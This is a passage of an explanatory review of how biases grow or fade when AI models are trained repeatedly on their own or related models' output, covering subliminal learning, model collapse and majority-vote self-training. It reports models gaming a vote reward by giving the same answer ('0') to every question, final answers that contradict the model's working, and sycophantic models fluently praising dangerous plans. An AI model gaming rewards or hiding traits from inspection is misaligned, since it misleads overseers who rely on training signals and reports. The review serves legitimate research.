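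An error can grow over repeated rounds even though all the gains are below 1. Suppose H overstates the benefit of rail by 10 points in every large city, but knows that hilly cities are different and takes 10 points off for them. H's answers for hilly cities are then correct. If the general rule keeps 90% of its weight per round and the exception keeps 50%, the next model overstates the benefit in hilly cities by 4 points (9 − 5), and the one after that by 5.6 (8.1 − 2.5). Both the bias and the correction shrink, but the correction shrinks faster. An overseer's broad rules should therefore outlast the exceptions. If the learner copied its targets exactly, with ε at zero, the gain would be 1 and neither the bias nor the correction would change.

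### Traits that the training data don't show

In all of these cases, someone could in principle find the bias by counting labels or reading answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. In the usual version, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. After training, it often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

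Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but did not find it between models that started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights and one then changes, training the other to match its outputs moves the other's weights in a similar direction, even if the outputs are unrelated to the change. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore produce the same change in a student that started with the same weights.

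Later work identified some of the steps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity. Students learned a closely aligned vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. Vectors from OLMo models didn't help predict number lists from Qwen models, which fits the idea that each model represents cats in its own way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal depends mostly on rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

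The condition that teacher and student share a base model turned out to be too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much the typical student among these exceeded its own control.

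| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

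Every row showed more transfer than chance could explain, so the teacher and student don't need to share a base model, but sharing one made the effect much stronger. The teachers had an almost complete preference for their animal, so the gain through numbers alone was roughly 0.35 when teacher and student were the same model and a few hundredths for most other pairs. If the same fraction got through in each round, a trait passed on only through numbers would nearly vanish after three or four rounds. These figures are rough because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language.

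The choice of base model matters less when the training signal is richer. Tang and colleagues also used a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared a base with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Selecting data can also transmit a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique in which a biased model only scores existing examples, and training on the ones it favours passes on its bias. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that such effects can cross between model families. An assistant that helps H choose which answers to keep could therefore influence the next model without writing any of the training data.

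Conditions for transfer are often good in iterated amplification, because the new model is closely related to the assistants whose output shaped its training data, whether developers restart from the same base model or continue from the last round's weights. H's part in the work may weaken the signal, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the teacher's responses destroys it. An answer that H writes from scratch should therefore carry less of the signal than one that H approves unchanged. This protection isn't certain, though, because when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia.

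Developers would also have to test the new model carefully, because a hidden trait may appear only in some settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when that instruction was present, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concludes that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's weights.

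The student's trait may also differ slightly from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 traits, using teachers and students with the same starting point, and found that related traits tend to transfer together. A developer who knows that the assistants favour rail should therefore also test the next model on trams and ferries, with the same opening instructions it had in training.

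## What happens to a bias when models are trained repeatedly on their own output?

Researchers have many times repeated distillation without an overseer, training each new model only on what the last one wrote. They did this mainly out of concern that future models will learn from a web full of AI-written text. These experiments cover only the distillation half of iterated amplification, but they show what the learner does to a bias when the overseer contributes nothing.

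### Model collapse

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, the damage that builds up when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which it confuses different kinds of data and its output barely resembles the original data. In one experiment, a small language model, OPT-125M, was trained on Wikipedia articles, and each later model was trained on its predecessor's text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose at first on real articles, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

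Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in the average error on real data as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions concern the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. Two groups drew opposite conclusions from one graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other took it as evidence that collapse is avoidable because the error had stopped rising.

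None of the eight definitions singles out a lean in one direction, which is what matters for an overseer's bias.

### Losing variety and leaning one way

Repeatedly training models on their own output can eliminate all variety in their answers without favouring any particular answer on average. Suppose a model recommends rail in 70% of its answers and buses in the rest. The developer samples 100 answers, trains the next model to match their exact proportions, and repeats the process. If 74 of the sampled answers recommend rail, the next model recommends rail 74% of the time. Eventually, after about 120 rounds on average, all 100 sampled answers will recommend the same option, and the other never returns. Random sampling is not biased toward either option, so the average share for rail across many such chains of models stays at 70% throughout, with seven in ten chains ending with rail and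 three in ten with buses.

Training on more data each round slows this process. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With 10,000 answers per round, the transit chain would take about 12,000 rounds to collapse. After ten rounds, its preference for rail would typically have moved by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 14 points with 100 answers per round.

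Sampling more answers, however, doesn't slow the growth of a lean. In the earlier example of a model that generates answers at a temperature of 0.9, the preference for rail rose from 70% to 92% in ten rounds, and with enough data practically every chain would show the same rise. A lean can also grow while variety stays the same, as when every cost estimate drops by $1 million but their spread doesn't change.

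Repeating an experiment helps distinguish random drift from systematic bias, because drift moves runs in different directions while bias moves most of them in the same direction.

### Replacing the old data or adding to them

Early experiments on model collapse usually discarded the old data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each model's output to it. The error then stayed bounded instead of growing from round to round, even though real data made up a shrinking share of the total. Later proofs that Schaeffer and colleagues cite confirm that the error stays bounded.

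The cost of the rail design shows why this works. Suppose the first model learns from 100 real cost figures that average $100 million and typically vary by $10 million. Its estimate of the average is typically off by $1 million. Each model then generates 100 new figures for the next. If these replace the old ones, every round adds a new random error of about $1 million. If they are added to the old ones, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its random error counts for a tenth as much. The squares of these weights add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical total error is $1 million times the square root of that sum, so it never exceeds about $1.28 million.

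Suppose each model also writes figures averaging $1 million below its own estimate. If the data accumulate, these shortfalls add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … million dollars, a sum that grows without limit. The table gives the random error and the shortfall separately, in millions of dollars.

| Data for each round | Random error after 10 rounds | Random error after 50 | Shortfall after 10 rounds | Shortfall after 50 |
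|---|---|---|---|---|
| New figures replace old | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10 | 50 |
| New figures join old | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Accumulating data thus keeps random error from growing without limit, but it only slows the growth of a consistent bias. Including a fixed share of real data in every training set does limit the bias. If that share is 10%, the shortfall levels off at $9 million.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues always generated their data with some randomness. They left for future work the case where a model always picks its most likely output, which matters here because picking outputs this way tends to create a bias.

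Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst forecasts of collapse are unrealistic because developers don't discard the web's existing data after training a model. This is a fair point about models that learn from the web, but it is less reassuring for iterated amplification. There, each team should answer better than the one before, so a developer has good reason to discard the older answers. Keeping them would slow a drift, but the new model would then learn partly from weaker work.

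### Four experiments on particular biases

Four experiments followed a particular bias or trait over several rounds. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the political slant of news articles written by GPT-2, an old and small language model. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied a linguistic bias, the tendency to replace irregular forms with regular ones. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) planted new traits in models and tracked whether the traits grew. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measured the link between gender and occupation. The table gives model sizes in parameters, roughly the number of weights.

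| Experiment | Model | Rounds | Starting weights | Data per round | Measure of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 10 | Unclear | 1,518 news articles | Share of articles that a classifier rates right-leaning |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA-2 and Mistral, 7 billion each | 10 | Same base model every round | 50,000 passages before filtering | Share of regular verb forms, among others |
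| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 to 32 billion; Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | Up to 20 | Mostly the same base model; some runs continued | Mostly 30 to 1,000 examples | Another model's score for the planted trait |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5 | Both versions | 27,752 biographies | Gap between men and women in how often the model recognises their occupation |

The GPT-2 entry says "unclear" because the description of the method leaves open whether each model started from GPT-2 or from its predecessor.

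### Biases the model already had

GPT-2 already leaned away from the left before the experiment. When Wang and colleagues gave it passages to continue, drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, their classifier rated 46.8% of the continuations right-leaning and 47.9% centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and training on model-written articles raised it to 67.6% by the sixth round. If one third counts as neutral, the lean grew from about 20 percentage points to 34 over those six rounds. Each round multiplied the lean by about 1.09 on average, and later rounds left it roughly unchanged.

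The classifier's ratings may mean little by the tenth round, because it had learned from human news and GPT-2's articles had become repetitive and largely incoherent. Two other versions kept the text readable, one by including 10% of the real articles in every round and the other by accumulating all the data. Their right-leaning shares fell to about 42% and 43%. So with balanced human articles, the lean grew only when the text also deteriorated.

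Wang and colleagues' evidence that a bias can grow without collapse comes from a second setup, in which the first model learned only from centrist articles. Including 10% of those articles in every round kept the text readable, yet the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But the human articles were all centrist, so the chain was becoming more like its original data, not more biased than that data. The experiment does show that adding human data to each round keeps a chain close to that data's slant, whatever it is. If a developer adds answers that H wrote alone to every round, those answers will carry H's bias too.

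The linguistic bias grew more steadily. Over ten rounds, the share of regular verb forms in LLaMA-2's output rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German, and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. The model was writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third round, while very common forms such as "went" lasted until the tenth. Rare sentence patterns also lost more variety than common ones. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Bayesian chains predict this order, because learners lose inherited patterns fastest when they see few examples of them.

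Guo and colleagues also tested whether filtering the text would help. One version kept everything, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that scored best on tests of how well a passage conveys information. One test was whether a larger model could answer questions from the passage. After ten rounds, the share of regular verb forms was 87% with no filter and 86% with the random one, but only 71% with the quality filter, even though it wasn't designed to protect irregular verbs. By contrast, the program in Ren and colleagues' experiment improved the models' rules without reducing their bias, so a general check on quality may or may not reduce a particular bias.

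Some effects also changed direction. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. In the unfiltered runs, this measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three rounds, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A researcher who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that self-training makes language more systematic. When the chain started from artificial text with no irregular forms, the measure began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, close to the earlier 0.31. The starting data had little influence on the end point, as the theory of learner chains would suggest.

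### The gap between men and women

Proskurina and colleagues gave a model a person's biography and asked it to choose between the person's real occupation and a similar one. They measured the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women in each of 28 occupations, then took the root mean square of those differences. Zero would mean the model was equally accurate for men and women in every occupation.

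The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography, so it wrote only about half of the text. In the other, it wrote the whole biography after seeing three human-written examples. Some chains of training rounds continued from the previous round's weights, while others restarted from the same model each time. Round 0 refers to the model after training on human-written biographies.

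| Training | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

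The gap widened at first in all four chains that used model-written text, but not in the one that kept training on human biographies. In the first row, the gaps for some occupations changed much more than the combined figure. When the options were "nurse" and "physician", the model recognised female nurses more often than male nurses by 9 points at round 0 and by 43 points after five rounds. When the options were "attorney" and "paralegal", it recognised male attorneys more often than female attorneys, and the difference grew from 21 points to 49 over the same rounds.

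Even so, these figures are noisy. Proskurina and colleagues report one value per round, without a margin of error. In the restarted runs with human openings, the gap for nurses was 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. The table is better evidence that model-written text widens the gap than it is of any precise rate of growth.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results for the chain in the first row. A gender stereotype score called SoFA doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02. On another test, the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence in 55.6% of cases, down slightly from 57.8%. The gap between how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies kept growing, but it grew almost as much with human text alone, so model-written text cannot be the main cause.

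### Traits planted for the experiment

Most of the seven traits that Roe and colleagues trained into models did not grow over repeated rounds. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional tone they called bliss. For each trait, they trained a first model on examples of it. Each model then wrote the training data for the next, which started again from the original weights. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions for each trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

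When the models trained on documents, 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) met this test. In most of the other runs, the trait stayed about the same or faded. The word "idempotent" in the paper's title describes an operation that changes nothing when repeated, which corresponds to a gain of 1.

Growth also depended on the exact setup. In conversations, superstitious optimism grew when researchers planted it with 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 new ones, but when they started with 26, it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. Bliss stayed at a similar level with 250 or 1,000 new examples per round, and in a separate set of runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

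Roe and colleagues then repeated settings that had produced growth in conversations. When they reused the first model with the trait and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and the trait was hopelessness in 36 of those 43. When they also planted the trait again from scratch, it grew in 1 of 170 runs. By the earlier test, most of the growth looks like random drift, which is more likely with small training sets.

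### Whether the weights carry over

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. In their main version, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who like each new version better than the first. When each round continued from the last one's weights, optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to the maximum score. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Optimism also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the latest model's predecessor instead.

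When every round restarted from the original weights, the score rose only with a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant during training, and even then it stopped rising after the second round.

A short calculation may explain why. Suppose a trait is a points stronger than in the original model, and one round of preference training pushes the next model ka points in the same direction. If that model continues from its predecessor's weights, it already has a and ends at a + ka, so each round multiplies the excess by 1 + k. If it restarts from the original weights, it ends at ka, so each round multiplies the excess by k. With k at 0.3, an excess of 5 points grows to about 19 after five continued rounds but almost vanishes after five restarted ones.

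Restarting therefore helps only while k is below 1, and heavy training could raise k above that. DPO's β setting controls how strongly training resists moving the model away from its starting weights. For an ideal learner with unlimited pairs and training, k would be 1/β if we measure the trait in log-odds. Roe and colleagues used β between 0.025 and 0.4, which would make k at least 2.5 for such a learner. Their runs made one pass through at most 600 pairs, so the actual k was presumably far smaller. Restarting may give less protection to a developer who trains much more heavily.

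Continuing from the old weights did not by itself make the bias grow. Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting, and found no significant amplification. Training a model to imitate its own typical output should shift it little in any direction. The preference pairs shift it in a particular direction, and continuing from the old weights lets the shifts from each round accumulate.

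Restarting offered less protection against existing biases. All the growth in regular verb forms occurred in chains that returned to the same base model every round. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training makes the gender gap worse, but their results support this only for biographies with human openings, where the gap ended at 19.4 with continued weights and 17.9 with restarts. For whole biographies, the gap was smaller with continued weights, at 13.5 compared with 18.9 for restarts. That smaller gap may not be an improvement, because the continued model also lost accuracy, identifying 80% of occupations correctly at round 0 but only 72% after five rounds.

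### Does a growing bias ruin the text?

If bias grew only as the text deteriorated, developers would notice the deterioration and stop training. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural shield. In one of their runs, the optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

However, their results include exceptions. Some increasingly sycophantic models still wrote fluent answers while praising users for dangerous plans, such as stopping their medication. Under continued preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. A developer who checked only whether the answers made sense could miss the change.

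Proskurina and colleagues also say that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this. In the continued chain with human openings, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only fell from 42.1% to 42.0%. After five rounds, though, the MMLU score had dropped to 32.1%, so the model was also getting worse in other ways. In the continued chain that wrote whole biographies, it fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

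Perplexity was misleading. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the chain with human openings, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data. The drop means that those biographies became easier for the model to predict, not that the model became better at predicting human writing. In the GPT-2 experiment, perplexity also fell as the articles became repetitive. Developers should measure it on human text that no model has trained on.

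The MMLU score of the chain trained only on human biographies also fell, to 34.6%, but its gender gap did not widen. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies was apparently enough to erode general knowledge, whereas the wider gap came from the model-written text.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same separation inside GPT-2. Across 66 trained versions, they found 3,243 neurons whose weights changed along with the political lean and 1,033 whose weights changed along with text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, which they take as evidence that the bias and the decline in quality have different mechanisms. The overlap fits their view, since chance would produce about 364 if the groups were unrelated. But these correlations don't show that either group of neurons causes the bias or the decline in quality.

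### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they follow different kinds of bias. A base model has little tendency to sound mystical or hopeless, so restarting from it pulls a planted trait back towards zero. It does tend to prefer regular verbs, and restarting brings that preference back every round. In learner-chain terms, a planted trait goes against the prior and an existing bias comes from it, so we would expect planted traits to fade and existing biases to grow or persist, which is roughly what happened.

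Guo and colleagues ran every condition five times, and in the unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs the share of regular verb forms ended between 85% and 89% each time, which shows a systematic bias. The few planted traits that grew rarely did so again when researchers replanted them, so their growth looks more like chance.

The effect of the amount of data is harder to interpret. More examples made planted traits steadier, as the theory predicts. But the linguistic bias grew by 25 points with 50,000 passages per round, even though that much data should have slowed any pull from the prior. The way the models generated text probably explains part of this. Guo and colleagues usually used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, so every round favoured common forms no matter how many passages it contained. After ten rounds, the share of regular verb forms reached 92% at a temperature of 0.5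 and 81% at a temperature of 1. GPT-2 always produced the most likely continuation, which favours common patterns even more strongly. Wang and colleagues also found in their 2025 simulations that a bias can grow without any sampling error.

Model size may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. The two experiments on social and political bias used very small models, so their results may not carry over to large ones. However, the linguistic bias grew in 7-billion-parameter models, while planted traits usually didn't grow in either smaller or larger models. No one has yet tracked the same existing bias across a wide range of model sizes while holding other conditions fixed.

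The experiments also use different thresholds for growth. Roe and colleagues require a rise of 15 points, slightly more than the 13.9-point rise in GPT-2's right-leaning share. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a threshold that high can miss slow growth. A trait that starts at 40 points with a gain of 1.05 would reach only about 54 after six rounds. The 20-round runs are more convincing, because at that gain the score would have reached the top of the scale.

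Whether a developer of iterated amplification should restart or continue training therefore depends on where the bias comes from. If H's judgments keep rewarding the same fault, the bias can grow with each round of continued training, and restarting can stop this as long as each round's training is light. If the base model already overrates rail, restarting won't help, and the developer needs to correct the base model or the training answers.

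## What happens when the loop includes voting, self-judging or search?

Plain self-training has no step that improves a model's answers before the next model learns from them. Other experiments add one, using a team, a vote, a judge or a search. The oldest of these experiments came with the original proposal.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five computing puzzles. In each one, the model, X, received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. In one, the facts described a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and X had to work out where an item ended up after the rule was applied up to 63 times. The other four were finding the shortest route through a network, working out a variable's value from a list of definitions, finding the label that belongs to a connected group of points, and adding up a function's values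 over all inputs that fit a pattern.

H, the hand-written algorithm that played the overseer, split each question in a fixed way. To apply the rule 12 times, H asked X where six applications would take the item, then where six more would take the result. For 13 applications, H looked up one further step. The lookups always returned the correct fact.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task. X was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be correct at once. These losses stayed small. The easiest questions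 needed only lookups, so the team soon answered them perfectly, and the next level could build on reliable answers.

In the route-finding task, H also checked X's suggestions. H compared two candidates for the first step, one of which might be a random neighbouring point, and rejected any candidate that the network didn't connect to the start. H could therefore improve on X even when X was wrong.

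The experiments did not test a biased overseer, because H's method was sound and its lookups were always right. If H always forgot the extra step for odd numbers, the team would apply the rule only twice when asked for three applications. When asked for seven, it would use X's faulty answer for three twice and apply the rule four times. When asked for 63, it would apply the rule 32 times. Each level doubles the shortfall and adds one, which is the simple recurrence with a gain of 2. X could match its team perfectly throughout, so the training scores would not reveal the error, and the team would still answer questions about 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 applications correctly.

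### An overseer that fails on purpose

Richard Möhn used a small version of the 2018 system, with overseers that sometimes fail, to study when amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports that the student became more reliable than the amplified team that taught it. In the 2018 system, which had a reliable overseer, the student was always slightly worse than its team.

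We would expect this if H's failures were random, because a student that learns H's usual answer can ignore them. If H always failed on the same kind of question, the student would learn the failure.

Möhn acknowledged that the model was tiny and the tasks were easy, that the experiments yielded few insights, and that mistakes made some of the other results useless. Möhn had planned to repeat the test with a learner trained on rewards, but left alignment research in 2020.

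### Training on the majority answer

More recent experiments replace the team with a vote. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every answer that matches it. The next vote uses the updated model. The vote is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step, although each round is a single small update and a run may have hundreds of rounds. Nobody supplies correct answers or checks the model's, so the loop has no outside signal.

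In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly.

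The loop also made the model more accurate than its first majority vote. In one run with a smaller model, single answers after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. As the model improved, its majority votes became more accurate, which gave it better labels to train on.

Labels can often be wrong without preventing these gains. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. This is possible because a wrong answer still correctly gets no reward if it differs from the wrong label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose that out of 100 answers to a question, 17 give the same wrong number, 10 are right, and the other 73 are scattered over different wrong numbers. The repeated wrong number wins the vote, but the 73 scattered answers still get no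 reward, so 73% of the rewards are correct.

The percentage of correct rewards makes the signal look safer than it is, because the only answer that gets rewarded is wrong. Scattered errors protect the model only until its answers start to agree. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 90 out of 100, at most 10% of the rewards can still be correct.

### Questions on which the majority starts out wrong

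He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this loop leads on a single question. If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, a full step of training against the current vote would raise it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training resists change. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same amount each time. With β at 1, a share of 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The three-way vote with perfect copying needed three rounds to get from 60% to 80%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but they go in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right.

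The model therefore has to prefer the correct answer early in training. He et al. trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of using a vote. On only three problems, training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual questions during majority-vote training. Across three models and two tests, 44.5% of questions started and stayed right, 21.6% became worse, and 0.7% were newly learned. The table gives the figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

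| Model | Questions that became worse | Questions newly learned | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

All three scores rose, mainly because the models became consistent on questions they could already often solve. A developer who looked only at the average would not see the damage in the first row. Llama must have lost only some of its accuracy on many of the questions that "became worse". If it had always failed that 53.8% of questions, it could not have scored above 46.2%, but it scored 52.1%.

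On the questions that Llama lost or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that performance on a question rarely recovered once it had worsened. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' earlier finding that the answer to a question did not switch once it had settled.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more answers only makes that answer more certain to win, as with the three-way vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a model generally can't identify this error without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

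*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, which is where an overseer would most want help. When the majority is wrong, an existing bias grows until almost every answer has it.

### Collapse into a single answer

A longer run can also destroy abilities the model already had. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems. At first, training on the model's majority answers worked about as well as training on correct answers. On the hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned the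 maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model whose final answers did not match its working. After 846 training steps on science questions, a small Qwen model still worked towards the correct result, such as 68.4 grams of sugar for a solution, but then gave "0" as its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a model trained on mathematics.

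The proof by He and colleagues doesn't predict this. It treats each question separately and assumes that the initial majority answer to each one stays the same. But one network answers all the questions, and it can learn to win every vote by giving the same answer to all of them. The bias towards "0" may have been negligible in the original model. Training created or enlarged it because answering "0" was an easy way to earn rewards.

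He and colleagues varied the training settings, and nearly all of them led to a rise followed by a fall. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The amount of data mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model memorise answers without changing its general behaviour. This fits their measurements, in which the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

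A stranger test used 32 problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. Soon every label was wrong, yet the model still improved on two other sets of problems. Training on a wrong answer can apparently strengthen useful habits, such as committing to a line of reasoning, while entrenching the error on that question. An overseer who checked only new questions would see the improvement but miss the errors on the training questions.

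Iterated amplification probably can't rely on small data sets for protection, because its training questions have to cover so many possible subquestions.

### Repairs that use no outside answers

Several groups have tried to make voting safer without adding outside information. Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a question changes. While it is still changing, they reduce the rewards and give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested question has settled, they skip many of its updates. Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, this raised the average score over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also cut the share of questions on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

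Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Across five models and six tests, the ordinary method improved the final score in 23 of 30 runs, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Their method collapsed in two runs and matched or beat the best existing method in 24. No adjustment for close votes could have prevented one of the worst failures, in which a small Qwen model became almost unanimous on a set of competition problems while its accuracy fell to zero.

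*Co-rewarding* adds reworded versions of the questions, so that an answer has to stay the same when the wording changes. It reports stable training where majority voting collapsed. But the closely related Co-Reward method still collapsed in three of Wang and colleagues' 30 runs, as many as majority voting. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrase, but not an error the model makes under both wordings, such as always leaving out maintenance costs.

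Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. This adds outside information, but only to decide when to stop. It would preserve the gains in average accuracy but would not correct wrong answers the model had already settled on.

### A model that scores its own answers

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, and it usually can't compare recommendations about a transit system. In another loop, the model scores each of its own answers and is then trained towards the ones that score well.

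The simplest score is the model's own confidence. He and colleagues compared several such scores on the same small model, and each had its own bias. One score multiplied the probabilities of all the words or parts of words in an answer. If each has a probability of 0.95, an answer with 20 of them scores 0.36 and one with 100 scores 0.006, so the model learned to be brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, and the model learned to lower that average by repeating predictable text. These biases towards short or repetitive answers came from the scoring formulas, and they grew because every update rewarded them again.

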